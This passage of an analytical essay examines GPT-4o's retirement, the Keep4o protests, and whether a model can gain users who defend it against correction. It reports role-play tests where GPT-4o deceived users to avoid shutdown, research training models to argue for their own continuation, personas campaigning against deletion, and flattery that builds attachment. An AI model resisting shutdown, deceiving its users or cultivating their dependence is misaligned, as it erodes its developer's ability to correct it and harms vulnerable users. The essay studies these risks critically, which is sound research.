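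By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The judge, Ethan Schulman, still had to address whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which that standard would not apply. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this was a design defect.

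A resolution may be years away. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 suits. Another wrongful-death case is proceeding separately in federal court. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt that case in favour of the California cases, partly because what OpenAI knew about the risk of harm to others might differ from what it knew about self-harm.

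State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight attorneys general on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. But these suits cover OpenAI's products in general, including its handling of children's data and its autonomous agents, so they aren't mainly about GPT-4o.

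These are all allegations, and lawyers choose which facts to put in a complaint. But the cases could produce better evidence about OpenAI's motives than any public statement, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. If staff did warn that GPT-4o was manipulative, those documents might show whether the warnings influenced the decision to remove it.

### How far the replacement was a correction

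Making GPT-5 the default was partly a correction. OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a fault in GPT-4o, trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and measured the result before the launch. Users did not reverse this change, and GPT-5 remained the default even for subscribers who had regained access to GPT-4o.

There is much less evidence that safety was why OpenAI removed the option to choose GPT-4o. Turley attributed that decision to simplicity, and OpenAI abandoned it for Plus subscribers within a day. Users therefore reversed the part of the August replacement that was least clearly a correction. But if GPT-4o was the more harmful model, the reversal reduced safety, because the people who most wanted its flattery could go back to it.

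Routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o was a correction. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was sending such conversations to "safer models", which implies it considered GPT-4o less safe for them. It kept doing so despite protests. The final retirement in February 2026 may also have been a correction in part, but OpenAI's stated reasons were commercial and no published document shows another motive.

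The main objection to calling any of this a correction is that OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-4o. The model stayed in ChatGPT for 109 days after the company published the clinicians' results, and API customers could use it for longer. The router partly answers this objection, because OpenAI may have thought GPT-4o acceptable for ordinary conversation as long as another model handled the dangerous moments. The company may also have accepted some risk to keep its subscribers.

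Many users also said GPT-4o had helped them, including disabled people who relied on its predictable replies. Their accounts can't establish that the model was safe, but a replacement could leave some of them worse off even if it reduced harm overall.

GPT-4o's successors also have faults. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot drew him into dark philosophical discussions and romanticised death. In a later account of its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI described recognising risks that emerge only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge". If the family's allegations are true, replacing GPT-4o did not remove the kind of danger described in the earlier lawsuits. The replacement could still have been a genuine but incomplete correction, since the clinicians'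 results suggest that by October 2025 the newer model was safer for people in distress.

### What six more months may have cost

The August protest gave paying customers another six months with GPT-4o. In principle, the extra harm from those months is

N × s × (b₄ₒ − b₅) × h

where N is the number of conversations with GPT-4o, s is the share that involved someone at risk, b₄ₒ and b₅ are the rates at which GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave bad replies to such people, and h is the average harm that a bad reply caused.

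None of these quantities is public. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated the same share for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the 0.15% rate for suicidal planning or intent applied to between 100,000 and 700,000 GPT-4o users, about 150 to 1,050 of them would have shown such signs in a given week.

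Those numbers give only a sense of scale. OpenAI's percentages cover all ChatGPT users, and people who deliberately chose GPT-4o may have been more attached or more vulnerable than average. The estimates of how many people used GPT-4o date from early 2026, and more may have used it the previous autumn. But the router moved some of the riskiest conversations to other models from September onwards. OpenAI has not published how often the router did this or how many risky conversations it missed.

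The difference between the models is just as uncertain. The clinicians' percentages are relative, so we can't calculate how many bad replies GPT-5 would have prevented without knowing GPT-4o's failure rate. The difference also changed during the six months, because GPT-5 improved in October. For the first eight weeks, the alternative to GPT-4o was a version of GPT-5 that did badly on OpenAI's own tests for emotional reliance and psychosis.

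Even a full count of bad replies would not show how many people they harmed. Some people in a crisis would have come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote, while GPT-4o may have helped others, or losing it may have distressed them. The number of lawsuits doesn't show this either, because families sue over only some deaths and several of the suits concern other periods. Adam Raine, for example, died months before the August protest.

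OpenAI could make a better estimate from its own records by comparing subscribers who chose GPT-4o with similar subscribers who used GPT-5, checking how often each group showed signs of crisis and how the model responded. The two groups would still differ in ways the records might not capture, since people chose their own model. The extra months probably did some harm, given GPT-4o's higher sycophancy and the clinicians' judgement of its replies, but nobody outside the company can yet say how much.

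## What GPT-4o itself said about being replaced

The claim about indirect advocacy supposes that GPT-4o gained defenders without arguing for itself. That is only partly true. GPT-4o wrote about the end of models when people asked it to, and some of the personas it played campaigned for AI rights through their users. There is much less evidence that it urged ordinary users to save it. The cases differ in how much the model contributed:

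- Silence: the model doesn't mention its replacement, and people defend it because they like how it treats them.
- Answering: somebody asks the model about being replaced, and it replies.
- Drafting: a user who has already decided to protest asks the model to write the post or letter.
- Soliciting: the model raises the subject itself and urges the user to act.

A model that asks its users to help it avoid replacement is advocating for itself directly. If a model never mentions its replacement, the transcript contains no evidence of its position. When asked about it, a model may or may not favour its own continuation, and a model that drafts a protest may only be doing what its user asked, as it would with a complaint to a landlord. These cases are harder to tell apart in long relationships. From April 2025, ChatGPT could refer to a user's past chats, so a persona that seemed to raise the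 subject spontaneously might have been repeating something its user had told it weeks before.

### Defenders the model didn't recruit

One user quoted by Fortune wrote that any model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it, "without saying a word". This is praise for the model's manner, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4o ever asked for help. The studies of #keep4o posts don't show this either, because the conversations behind the posts stayed private.

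The timing of the August 2025 protest is better evidence. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice and agreed to restore it the next day, so most protesters had little or no chance to tell the model about the removal, and it couldn't have learned of it in advance from its training data. Some Pro subscribers and API customers could still have discussed the removal with it, and GPT-4o may have talked to people about wanting to continue before anyone planned to remove it. But it can hardly have prompted most of the protest that got it restored.

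The later protests are different because paying users had two weeks in early 2026 to discuss a known retirement date with the model.

### The eulogy at the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write a farewell on the day it removed the model. In the launch broadcast, transcribed in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a presenter said the company would withdraw all its previous models and wanted to say a proper goodbye. She asked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 for a heartfelt but hopeful eulogy to ChatGPT's earlier models, to show that GPT-5 wrote better.

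GPT-4o's eulogy, which OpenAI had prepared before the demonstration, began by welcoming GPT-5 and saying goodbye to "the models that came before". Another line addressed those models as "you" and praised them for building connections around the world. The presenter called this line generic and preferred GPT-5's eulogy, which listed things people had done with the old models, such as passing tests, softening emails and saying what they couldn't quite say alone.

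Neither of the lines she read from GPT-4o's eulogy contained an objection, but the request was for a hopeful farewell, which made an objection unlikely. GPT-4o may not have been writing about itself, since it addressed its predecessors as "you". The eulogy shows that GPT-4o would write warmly about its successor on request. A message in which it pleads to stay may also reflect what a user asked for.

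OpenAI's choice of a eulogy may have mattered more than the words, because it presented the change as a death, if only as a joke, before any protester did. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman who campaigns for AI rights, said in The Guardian's *Maya's reply... 'When I'm told I'm just code, I feel unseen'* (2025) that Microsoft had held no eulogy when it upgraded Excel. He took the eulogy as a sign that people were forming real connections with AI.

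### Adler's role-play tests

In June 2025, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler asked in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to avoid being shut down. He had GPT-4o role-play as safety-critical software that, depending on the scenario, monitored scuba divers, helped diabetics control their blood sugar, flew a plane on autopilot or advised soldiers. It could then either hand over to safer software or only pretend to.

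GPT-4o kept itself running in up to 72% of cases, iAfrica reported, but in only 18% in one scenario. Choosing at random between two options would give about 50%, so GPT-4o was well above chance in one scenario and well below it in another. This suggests that the framing mattered more than any stable preference for survival. The 72% is also the highest result from several scenarios, so it isn't a good guide to the typical one.

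The model may also have recognised that the scenario was a test. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* quotes Adler's finding that when he showed ChatGPT the diving scenario and asked whether it was a test, it answered yes roughly 100% of the time. He accepted that it might choose differently if it believed the danger was real. But his question was leading, and a yes doesn't prove that the model had recognised the test during the original runs. A fairer check would ask the same question about genuine conversations and count how often the model wrongly called them tests.

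### Why role-play is weak evidence about ordinary chats

In a role-play test, the researchers write most of the story. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a different shutdown test, in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it a company email saying that its owners had given up that goal and were shutting it down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded from such results that these models "want to survive like we do". A simpler explanation is that a system trained to continue text predicts how a story like this usually continues.

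*Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of how models behave when their survival is at stake, uses even more suggestive prompts. They describe a "scenario simulation", offer two choices, and ask the model for both the thoughts it would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. This is close to asking the model to play a character with something to hide, and a model that does so may simply be following instructions.

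Adler's tests also measured deception rather than appeals to users for help, which are what matter here. The software in his stories could deceive its user but was not given the option of asking that user for help. A model might do one without the other. GPT-4o also had no way to replace itself in ChatGPT, so no ordinary user could have offered it Adler's choice.

Researchers can test for advocacy separately. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on example replies that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the model was asked whether it was alive. It said that it was not alive biologically, then explained that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another model then talked to each trained model for up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement and similar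 subjects, and a third scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own continuation, though it neither refused anything nor deceived anyone, so a test for deception alone would have missed it.

The same study compared examples in which the model had a personal stake in continuing with examples that removed that stake but still recommended continuation because of the practical losses. The examples with a personal stake had the stronger effect in new situations. The researchers were deliberately teaching self-preservation, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4o. But their results show that a model can learn to argue for its own continuation from ordinary-looking replies. The losses it learned to cite, such as working relationships and knowledge of the user, are much like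 the ones Keep4o supporters described.

Role-play may be less misleading as evidence of how GPT-4o would respond to the users most attached to it. Unlike someone asking for a recipe, a user who has spent a year with a named companion has been writing a story with it, and the news that OpenAI will remove the companion gives the model a reason to play an endangered character in that story. Adler's results suggest that GPT-4o's response would depend heavily on how the user presented the news.

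### Protest messages written with AI

Some people have reported that GPT-4o wrote the messages users sent to OpenAI's staff to protest its retirement, but the evidence for this is thin.

TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a summary of a talk-show segment from 10 November, reported that OpenAI employees were receiving threats and that many of the complaints seemed to be AI-generated. It attributed this to Rune Kvist, who worked at another company, AIUC, so the programme's account was already second-hand. The summary includes none of the messages, no count of them and no test of who or what wrote them. It also describes GPT-4o's retirement as already under way, more than two months before OpenAI announced it.

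The messages are plausible. Roon's post wishing for GPT-4o's death appeared on 6 November, in reply to a visibly distressed user, according to the #keep4o community. The Decoder reports that he later deleted it. An angry response in the following days would be unsurprising, and people who used a chatbot every day would naturally use one to write it.

It is reasonable to believe that some protesters used AI to write to OpenAI's staff, but nobody has established that GPT-4o wrote most of those messages, and there is no evidence that it suggested sending them. Other chatbots write in a similar style, so text that looks AI-generated needn't have come from GPT-4o. The campaign was also international, and some supporters may have written their own messages and used a model only to translate them.

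Even if the model only drafted protest letters when users asked, it could affect the overseer's judgement. A company that receives a thousand long, fluent letters may assume that a thousand people cared enough to spend an evening writing, but with a model's help, far fewer people could produce them in the same time. This applies to any campaign, but here the help would come from the model under threat. OpenAI could check whether the model had helped by asking people who complained for permission to look at their chats, which would also show whether the user or the model first suggested a protest.

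### Personas that campaigned through their users

Maya, Samadi's chatbot, is the clearest named case of a GPT-4o persona with a political role. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Samadi founded the United Foundation of AI Rights in December 2024 and that the idea came out of his conversations with GPT-4o. According to ITC.ua's *An AI rights advocacy group consisting of humans and AI has emerged*, the group claimed three human and seven AI members, its personas ran on GPT-4o, and Maya wrote many of its blog posts in whole or in part. In an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Can AIs suffer*, the chatbot said one of the group's aims was to protect "beings like me from deletion, denial and forced obedience".

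The group told The Guardian that founding it had been the AIs' idea. If that is accurate, Maya solicited help. But the claim comes from an organisation that exists to present AIs as having wishes of their own, and it published no transcript showing who first proposed the group. Samadi founded it eight months before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so it can't have begun as a campaign against that decision.

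The broadest evidence about such personas comes from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). Adele Lopez wanted to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had reportedly become psychotic. She read hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and used no AI in case it distorted the results. Psychosis was the exception, and more often she found people who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in their chatbot and then spent months posting on its behalf.

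The typical user Lopez described had shown little or no interest in AI before reporting an awakening in April 2025. In May they introduced the persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto it had written. By June the user and the persona had a joint project, such as a website, a new forum or a campaign for AI rights. Some users saved detailed descriptions of their persona so it could continue in another chat or on another company's model. Lopez traced almost all of these personas to ChatGPT and thought GPT-4o was the most likely source, though she called the evidence for that model circumstantial.

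Lopez found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. The rise came before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew at the end of April, so she put more blame on the 27 March update. Users credited ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, which arrived on 10 April. Activity fell after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, and many people in these communities grieved for it as a friend or lover. When OpenAI brought the model back, Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had arrived at a successful tactic by luck, but she later became less sure that it was luck.

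Her evidence for that suspicion is weak. She saw mainly what people posted, and had only a few transcripts of the conversations that led to the posts. In those, the user had often begun by pasting in someone else's prompt for awakening a persona. When she tried some of these prompts on GPT-5, about half of them worked. When a user asks for a persona and then wants a manifesto from it, the chatbot is closer to drafting advocacy than to soliciting it. The best sign of initiative in her account is that the chatbot itself often seemed to suggest moving the persona to another company's model.

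Lopez also can't tell us how often GPT-4o behaved this way with people who never posted about it, because she looked for accounts that fitted the pattern. In the discussion below her essay, she said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, as she assumed, 2,000 cases would be one user in 95,000, and 50,000 cases would be one in 3,800.

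Even such a small share, a few thousand people with campaigning personas, could have made up much of the movement if they had joined it, because Wu counted only 6,270 accounts posting with the #keep4o hashtag. Lopez didn't report how many did join, but one of her findings suggests that the overlap was limited. She was surprised that using a chatbot for sexual or romantic role-play didn't seem to make someone more likely to follow the pattern, whereas an interest in mysticism, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and mental illness did. Many Keep4o supporters, by contrast, described companionship.

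One reader objected to the word "parasitic". The reader argued that if people believe they have met a conscious being in danger, posting on its behalf is a kind of humanitarian aid, probably misguided but voluntary and sincere. The reader compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christians that described how the Bible spreads without mentioning that Christians believe it.

Lopez replied that she reserved the word for personas that harmed their users. She agreed that most of these people had good motives, such as altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbot had also encouraged an inflated sense of their own importance. In her view, a persona's behaviour can be parasitic even if the user consents to it, since an infected ant might also feel happy to spread its fungus.

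The users' motives matter less to the question of advocacy than where their belief came from, because someone can act from pure altruism on a belief the model gave them. According to Lopez, the personas often wrote of an "ache" at having no continuity once a chat ended. A persona that describes this to a sympathetic user gives them a reason to act without asking for anything. This falls between answering and soliciting, and a search of transcripts for requests would miss it. If the user already held the belief and the model merely agreed, the fault is ordinary sycophancy, though the user could still end up campaigning for the model.

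### The reported instruction to favour newer models

In early 2026, users accused OpenAI of scripting GPT-4o to present its replacement favourably. The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day* reported that a Reddit user had posted a screenshot of what appeared to be a system prompt. The text told GPT-4o that it would be retired on 13 February and that some users might be distressed. If a user discussed this, the model had to respond calmly and supportively. If a user asked what a newer model was like, it should frame the change as "positive, safe, and beneficial" and guide them towards confidence in the new model.

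Nobody has confirmed that the instruction was genuine. The person who posted the screenshot attributed it only to a credible source and qualified their complaint with "If true". The Daily Dot's report contains no confirmation or denial from OpenAI. Companies do use system prompts this way, as OpenAI did during the April 2025 rollback. But a screenshot is easy to fake, and the correct retirement date proves little because OpenAI had already announced it. Other users reported that ChatGPT had told them "it's not over" or had brought up the retirement unexpectedly. A hidden instruction could explain these replies, but the model could also have produced them without one. The evidence would be stronger if several people had independently obtained the same wording before the screenshot circulated.

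If the instruction was real, the part about staying calm is easy to defend. GPT-4o tended to validate its users, so without guidance it might have told a frightened person that they were right to despair. Omitting the instruction would not have made the reply neutral, because the model's earlier training would still have shaped it. The instruction didn't tell GPT-4o to raise the subject, and the promotional part applied only when somebody asked about newer models.

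That promotional part was not neutral. If OpenAI had told GPT-4o to frame the change as negative, unsafe and harmful, nobody would have called that balanced. The reported wording also set the same answer for every user, though some, such as an autistic user who relied on GPT-4o's predictability, might well have found its successor worse. A neutral script could have given the date, explained what would happen to old conversations and acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o.

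OpenAI would also have had reasons to want GPT-4o retired quietly. Its Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal, and by February OpenAI faced both protests and lawsuits over GPT-4o. Such a script could have served both distressed users and the company, so the motive behind it is hard to judge from the wording alone.

None of this would have made GPT-4o less corrigible, since a model that persuades its users to accept a replacement is helping its developer. Users would be the ones at risk of manipulation. Their attachment led some of them to defend GPT-4o, but it would also have made the model unusually persuasive when speaking on OpenAI's behalf.

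The instruction, if genuine, also limits what we can learn from GPT-4o's last two weeks in ChatGPT. If the model told a user in February 2026 that it was at peace with being replaced, the statement might have come from OpenAI's instruction, the user's hopes or the model's training, and we couldn't tell which from the transcript alone.

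## The argument that a silent model can gain advocates, and the objections

The argument that GPT-4o gained advocates doesn't depend on anything it wrote about its own replacement. It has four premises, which match the conditions for a case of indirect advocacy:

1. Training on people's approval gave GPT-4o a manner that made some users attached to it.
2. Attached users pressed OpenAI to keep the model.
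3. Their pressure changed what OpenAI did.
4. OpenAI had been trying to correct a faulty model.

If all four are true, GPT-4o's behaviour made it harder for OpenAI to correct GPT-4o, even if the model never asked anyone for help.

### Who has made the argument

The first two premises come from the unnamed researchers in VentureBeat's report, which called the process a "loyalty loop".

Roon, an OpenAI employee, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025. He meant that its training had made it prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing their delusions. He thought these traits could look like care in the short term but were unsafe. He also saw the campaign against the model's retirement as evidence of this problem.

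Roon had been uneasy since August, when he wrote in the week after the GPT-5 launch that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me". Kellogg reproduced the posts in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. Roon had received private messages asking him to bring the model back, and thought GPT-4o had clearly written many of them. His first-hand report is better evidence than the talk-show summary that described similar messages in November. But he was judging by style, and another user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o hadn't written them. If so, some people may have begun to write like the model.

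*Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who warned that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. The paper's source is the VentureBeat article, so the researcher is most likely roon, and the warning is probably not independent support.

In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed only the training behind the first premise. He was responding to OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update. He welcomed the disclosure but thought OpenAI had not learned enough of the right general lessons. He also called for OpenAI to test its models against every goal in its Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. He wrote the post months before anyone protested GPT-4o's removal, so it can't support the other three premises.

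The protest Roon cites is evidence of a fault in the model only if faulty models attract more protest than sound ones, and nobody has compared enough models to find out. If user support always counted against a model, a good model with grateful users would look as dangerous as a harmful one.

### Intention, training and selection

A model could gain defenders in at least three ways:

- Intention: the model has its own continuation as a goal and chooses replies because they will win defenders.
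- Training: the developer rewards replies that people like, so the model produces more of them. Some users become defenders as a by-product.
- Selection: a company withdraws some models and keeps others. If it tends to keep those with devoted users, such models become more common, even if no training step rewarded devotion.

Intention, training and selection would each leave different evidence. An intention should show up as similar behaviour across many unrelated conversations, especially if the model hides it. A developer could detect an effect of training by comparing versions trained with and without the reward for approval. Selection would show only over several generations of models, in records of why companies kept some and dropped others.

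Training is the explanation that best fits GPT-4o's case. The experiments on flattery and warmth make it plausible that training had an effect, while the tests and transcripts provide little evidence that GPT-4o pursued a strategy across conversations.

*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, argues that developers design the selection pressure themselves when they choose reward signals and measures of user retention. It also points out that companies now train new models on text that includes accounts of Keep4o. A later model could learn from these accounts that users can reverse a shutdown, and then deliberately seek the advocates that GPT-4o seems to have gained by accident. The essay offers no evidence that a model has done this.

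### The incentive to change a user's state

Researchers have a formal way to ask whether training gives a system a reason to influence its users. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In one of their examples, a program recommends posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. A similar diagram for a chatbot trained on users' ratings would be:

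```
reply → user's state → rating
reply → rating
```

The reply affects the rating directly because people judge whether it is correct and useful. It also affects the rating through the user's state, including mood and attachment.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the variable, to the reward. In the chatbot's diagram, the user's state lies on such a path.

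Whether the incentive is really there depends on the numbers. Let U be the reward when the system follows its best policy. Let U(X_d) be the reward if the variable X were as it would have been after some other decision d, with everything else unchanged. For a given situation, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E means the expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rating is the sum of a reply's usefulness and its effect on the user's mood.

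| Reply | Usefulness | Effect on mood | Rating | Rating if mood stays as after the candid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Flattering | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The flattering reply gets a rating of 4, and the candid reply gets a 3. The flattering reply would have earned only 2 if the user had been in the mood the candid reply would have produced. Because the flattering reply's effect on mood changes its rating, training on these ratings creates an incentive to influence mood.

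Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by changing the reward. Designers could reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user.

Ordinary preference training also uses a separate reward model to score replies, but that model learns from raters' choices, and a flattering reply can put a rater in a better mood. Its scores probably reflect some of the influence the redesign is meant to exclude. The thumbs-up data in the April 2025 update came from people in the middle of their own conversations, so it may have reflected more of that influence.

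Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a more general solution in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if a good outcome for it is hard to define and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Attachment to a chatbot also fits, since nobody can say exactly how attached a user should be.

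A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The developer works out what the user's state would have been after some default reply, then scores every possible reply as if the user were in that state. The last column of the table shows the scores with the candid reply as the default, and the candid reply now wins by 3 to 2.

The method has two limitations that matter for a companion chatbot. Experiments can identify these effects only over a single time step, so accounting for months of conversation would also require a reliable model of how users change. A system with no incentive to influence its users may still influence them as a side effect.

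Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Attachment may not be stable in this sense, since Kirk and colleagues increased it by making a model's manner warmer, without rewarding the model for anyone's attachment.

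To apply this to GPT-4o's retirement, we can extend the diagram beyond the rating:

```
user's state → protest → decision to keep the model
```

The reward signals OpenAI has described don't include one for staying in service. If that account is complete, GPT-4o could not have gained reward through the protest, so training gave it no instrumental control incentive over the protest or OpenAI's decision. Its defenders were a side effect of its incentive to please users.

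Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition, even those that every optimal policy would produce. A developer could therefore check a model for incentives to prevent its own retirement, correctly find none, and still release a model that reliably gains defenders.

### Selection between models

A model can also change who uses it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that alter the data they will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by changing its readers' interests or driving away readers who are hard to predict. A chatbot's ratings could similarly rise if people who dislike its manner leave and those who like it stay.

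An algorithm may have an incentive to cause such a shift but behave as if it had none. For example, if it learns only from immediate results, it can't learn to exploit changes that benefit it only later. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive and tested whether a change in the training procedure could reveal it.

In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, and its best guess for each was zero. A guess above 0.5 for one of them was less accurate but made the other number easier to predict in the next round. With ordinary training, the program did not make the less accurate guess. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several copies of the program in parallel. At intervals, the loop replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and made random changes to the training settings. The programs now often made the less accurate guess, which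 improved their later predictions, although the researchers had not changed the measure of success.

In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made readers' interests change earlier, faster and more. The researchers tried moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own influence. This solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

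A company that compares versions of a chatbot and keeps the one users prefer is also running an outer loop. OpenAI did this when it relied on an A/B test to launch the April 2025 update. Retirement decisions are a slower outer loop, because they can reflect attachments that took months to form and that no single training step measured. Krueger and colleagues did not test company decisions like these, and their outer loop ran many times, while a company makes only a few retirement decisions a year.

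A toy example with invented numbers shows how much selection could do without any effort by the models. Suppose a company has 1,000 models that users love and 1,000 that they don't. A loved model has a 0.5 chance of surviving each round of retirements, and an unloved one has a 0.1 chance. The expected numbers are:

| Stage | Loved models | Other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
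| After one round | 500 | 100 | 5 to 1 |
| After two rounds | 250 | 10 | 25 to 1 |

After n rounds the ratio is (0.5/0.1)ⁿ, or 5ⁿ. No model did anything to survive. The company's decisions alone produced the difference.

The result depends heavily on how much being loved improves a model's chance of survival. If it raised that chance only from 0.10 to 0.15, the ratio after two rounds would be 2.25 to 1. Nobody has measured the real advantage, and OpenAI's record doesn't suggest it is large. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT before it withdrew o3, which people valued mainly for reasoning and coding.

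Selection of this kind also only removes models, so lovable traits would become stronger over time only if developers copied them from the surviving models into new ones. That would be harmless if users loved these models because they were better. The danger is that a company could keep a faulty model because people love it, when it would have withdrawn an equally faulty model that nobody missed.

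### A persona's sincerity

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas applies the idea of selection to the personas Adele Lopez described, which spread through prompts and manifestos that users posted online. He argues that what spreads is a pattern of ideas that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom of that pattern.

A persona's sincerity is therefore weak evidence about why the pattern spreads. In Douglas's view, a persona could sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that spreads by exploiting its users. Apparent or even real suffering might help it spread, because people want to relieve suffering. He doesn't think we should dismiss what such personas say, and accepts that their arguments may be reasonable, but a persona's good intentions are no reason to be less cautious.

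Proof that GPT-4o had no goal of gaining defenders would not settle the safety question. If gaining defenders helps a trait survive, companies may still end up preserving that trait.

Douglas also predicts which personas will do the most harm, by analogy with parasites. A parasite that depends on long contact with one host benefits from keeping that host healthy, while one that spreads through contaminated surroundings can make its host very ill and still spread. A companion in a long private relationship should therefore tend to do less harm than a persona that gets its user to post a lot online. Many Keep4o supporters described private companionship, so his theory gives some reason to expect milder effects on them than on the people Lopez studied.

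The analogy has weaknesses, several of which Douglas lists himself. Ideas recombine more freely than genes, and language models can reason about how to spread. Companies also replace models within months and control the environment where any selection happens. He expected the personas to split into distinct types, and wrote that if they still looked uniform in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection.

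### Users as legitimate stakeholders

Critics of the argument can object that it treats customers as a security problem. People who paid for GPT-4o and organised their lives or work around it had a legitimate interest in its future. After the August backlash, Platformer recommended that AI companies give users at least several months to move to another model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. On this view, OpenAI was right to listen to its users and reverse its decision.

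Nearly all of this is compatible with the argument for indirect advocacy. People with a legitimate interest are entitled to a hearing and fair notice, but not to a veto over a safety correction, because a faulty model can also harm people who never chose to use it. The woman who sued over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT alleges that this happened to her.

The harder problem is how much weight the company should give to what users tell it. Suppose a lecturer gives everyone generous marks, and the students campaign to keep the lecturer. They have every right to, but the university should also look at how much they have learned. Similarly, if a model's flattery influenced its users' opinion of it, their support isn't independent evidence that the model is good for them.

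It is also possible that GPT-4o helped most of the people who loved it and seriously harmed a few. OpenAI would then have faced a conflict between the interests of two groups of users, even without any manipulation. A petition to keep the model would mostly represent the users it helped. The lawsuits put pressure on OpenAI from the other side.

### New Coke and other loved products

People protest the withdrawal of all kinds of products. In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced the recipe of its main drink with a sweeter one that had done well in taste tests. Customers objected, and in July the company brought back the original as Coca-Cola Classic. Nobody took the protest as evidence that the drink had acted to protect itself. A psychiatrist interviewed by Fortune was not surprised by people's attachment to chatbots, since people also form strong feelings for cars and houses.

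The comparison with New Coke shows that a product can gain effective defenders without language, intelligence or flattery. Indirect advocacy is not unique to AI, so the GPT-4o protest alone doesn't prove that the model had unusual powers. The two cases also have a similar cause. A sip can make a sweet drink seem better than a whole can would, and OpenAI's short test of the April 2025 update made flattery look better than it proved to be.

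But Coca-Cola was changing a flavour, not correcting a dangerous fault. A closer comparison would be a car with bad brakes whose owners campaigned against a recall. Even so, a car does not adapt its manner to each owner or comfort them when they are lonely. The Replika users whom De Freitas and colleagues surveyed expected to mourn their chatbot more than they would any car or brand. These are differences of degree, but they could make protests against correcting an AI stronger and more common.

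### Manipulation without intent

In everyday use, manipulating someone implies an aim. The objection is therefore right that it is misleading to accuse GPT-4o of manipulating its users into saving it if it had no aim of surviving. If people say GPT-4o resisted shutdown, they will have no clear words left for a future model that resists strategically, and the public may be slower to believe them.

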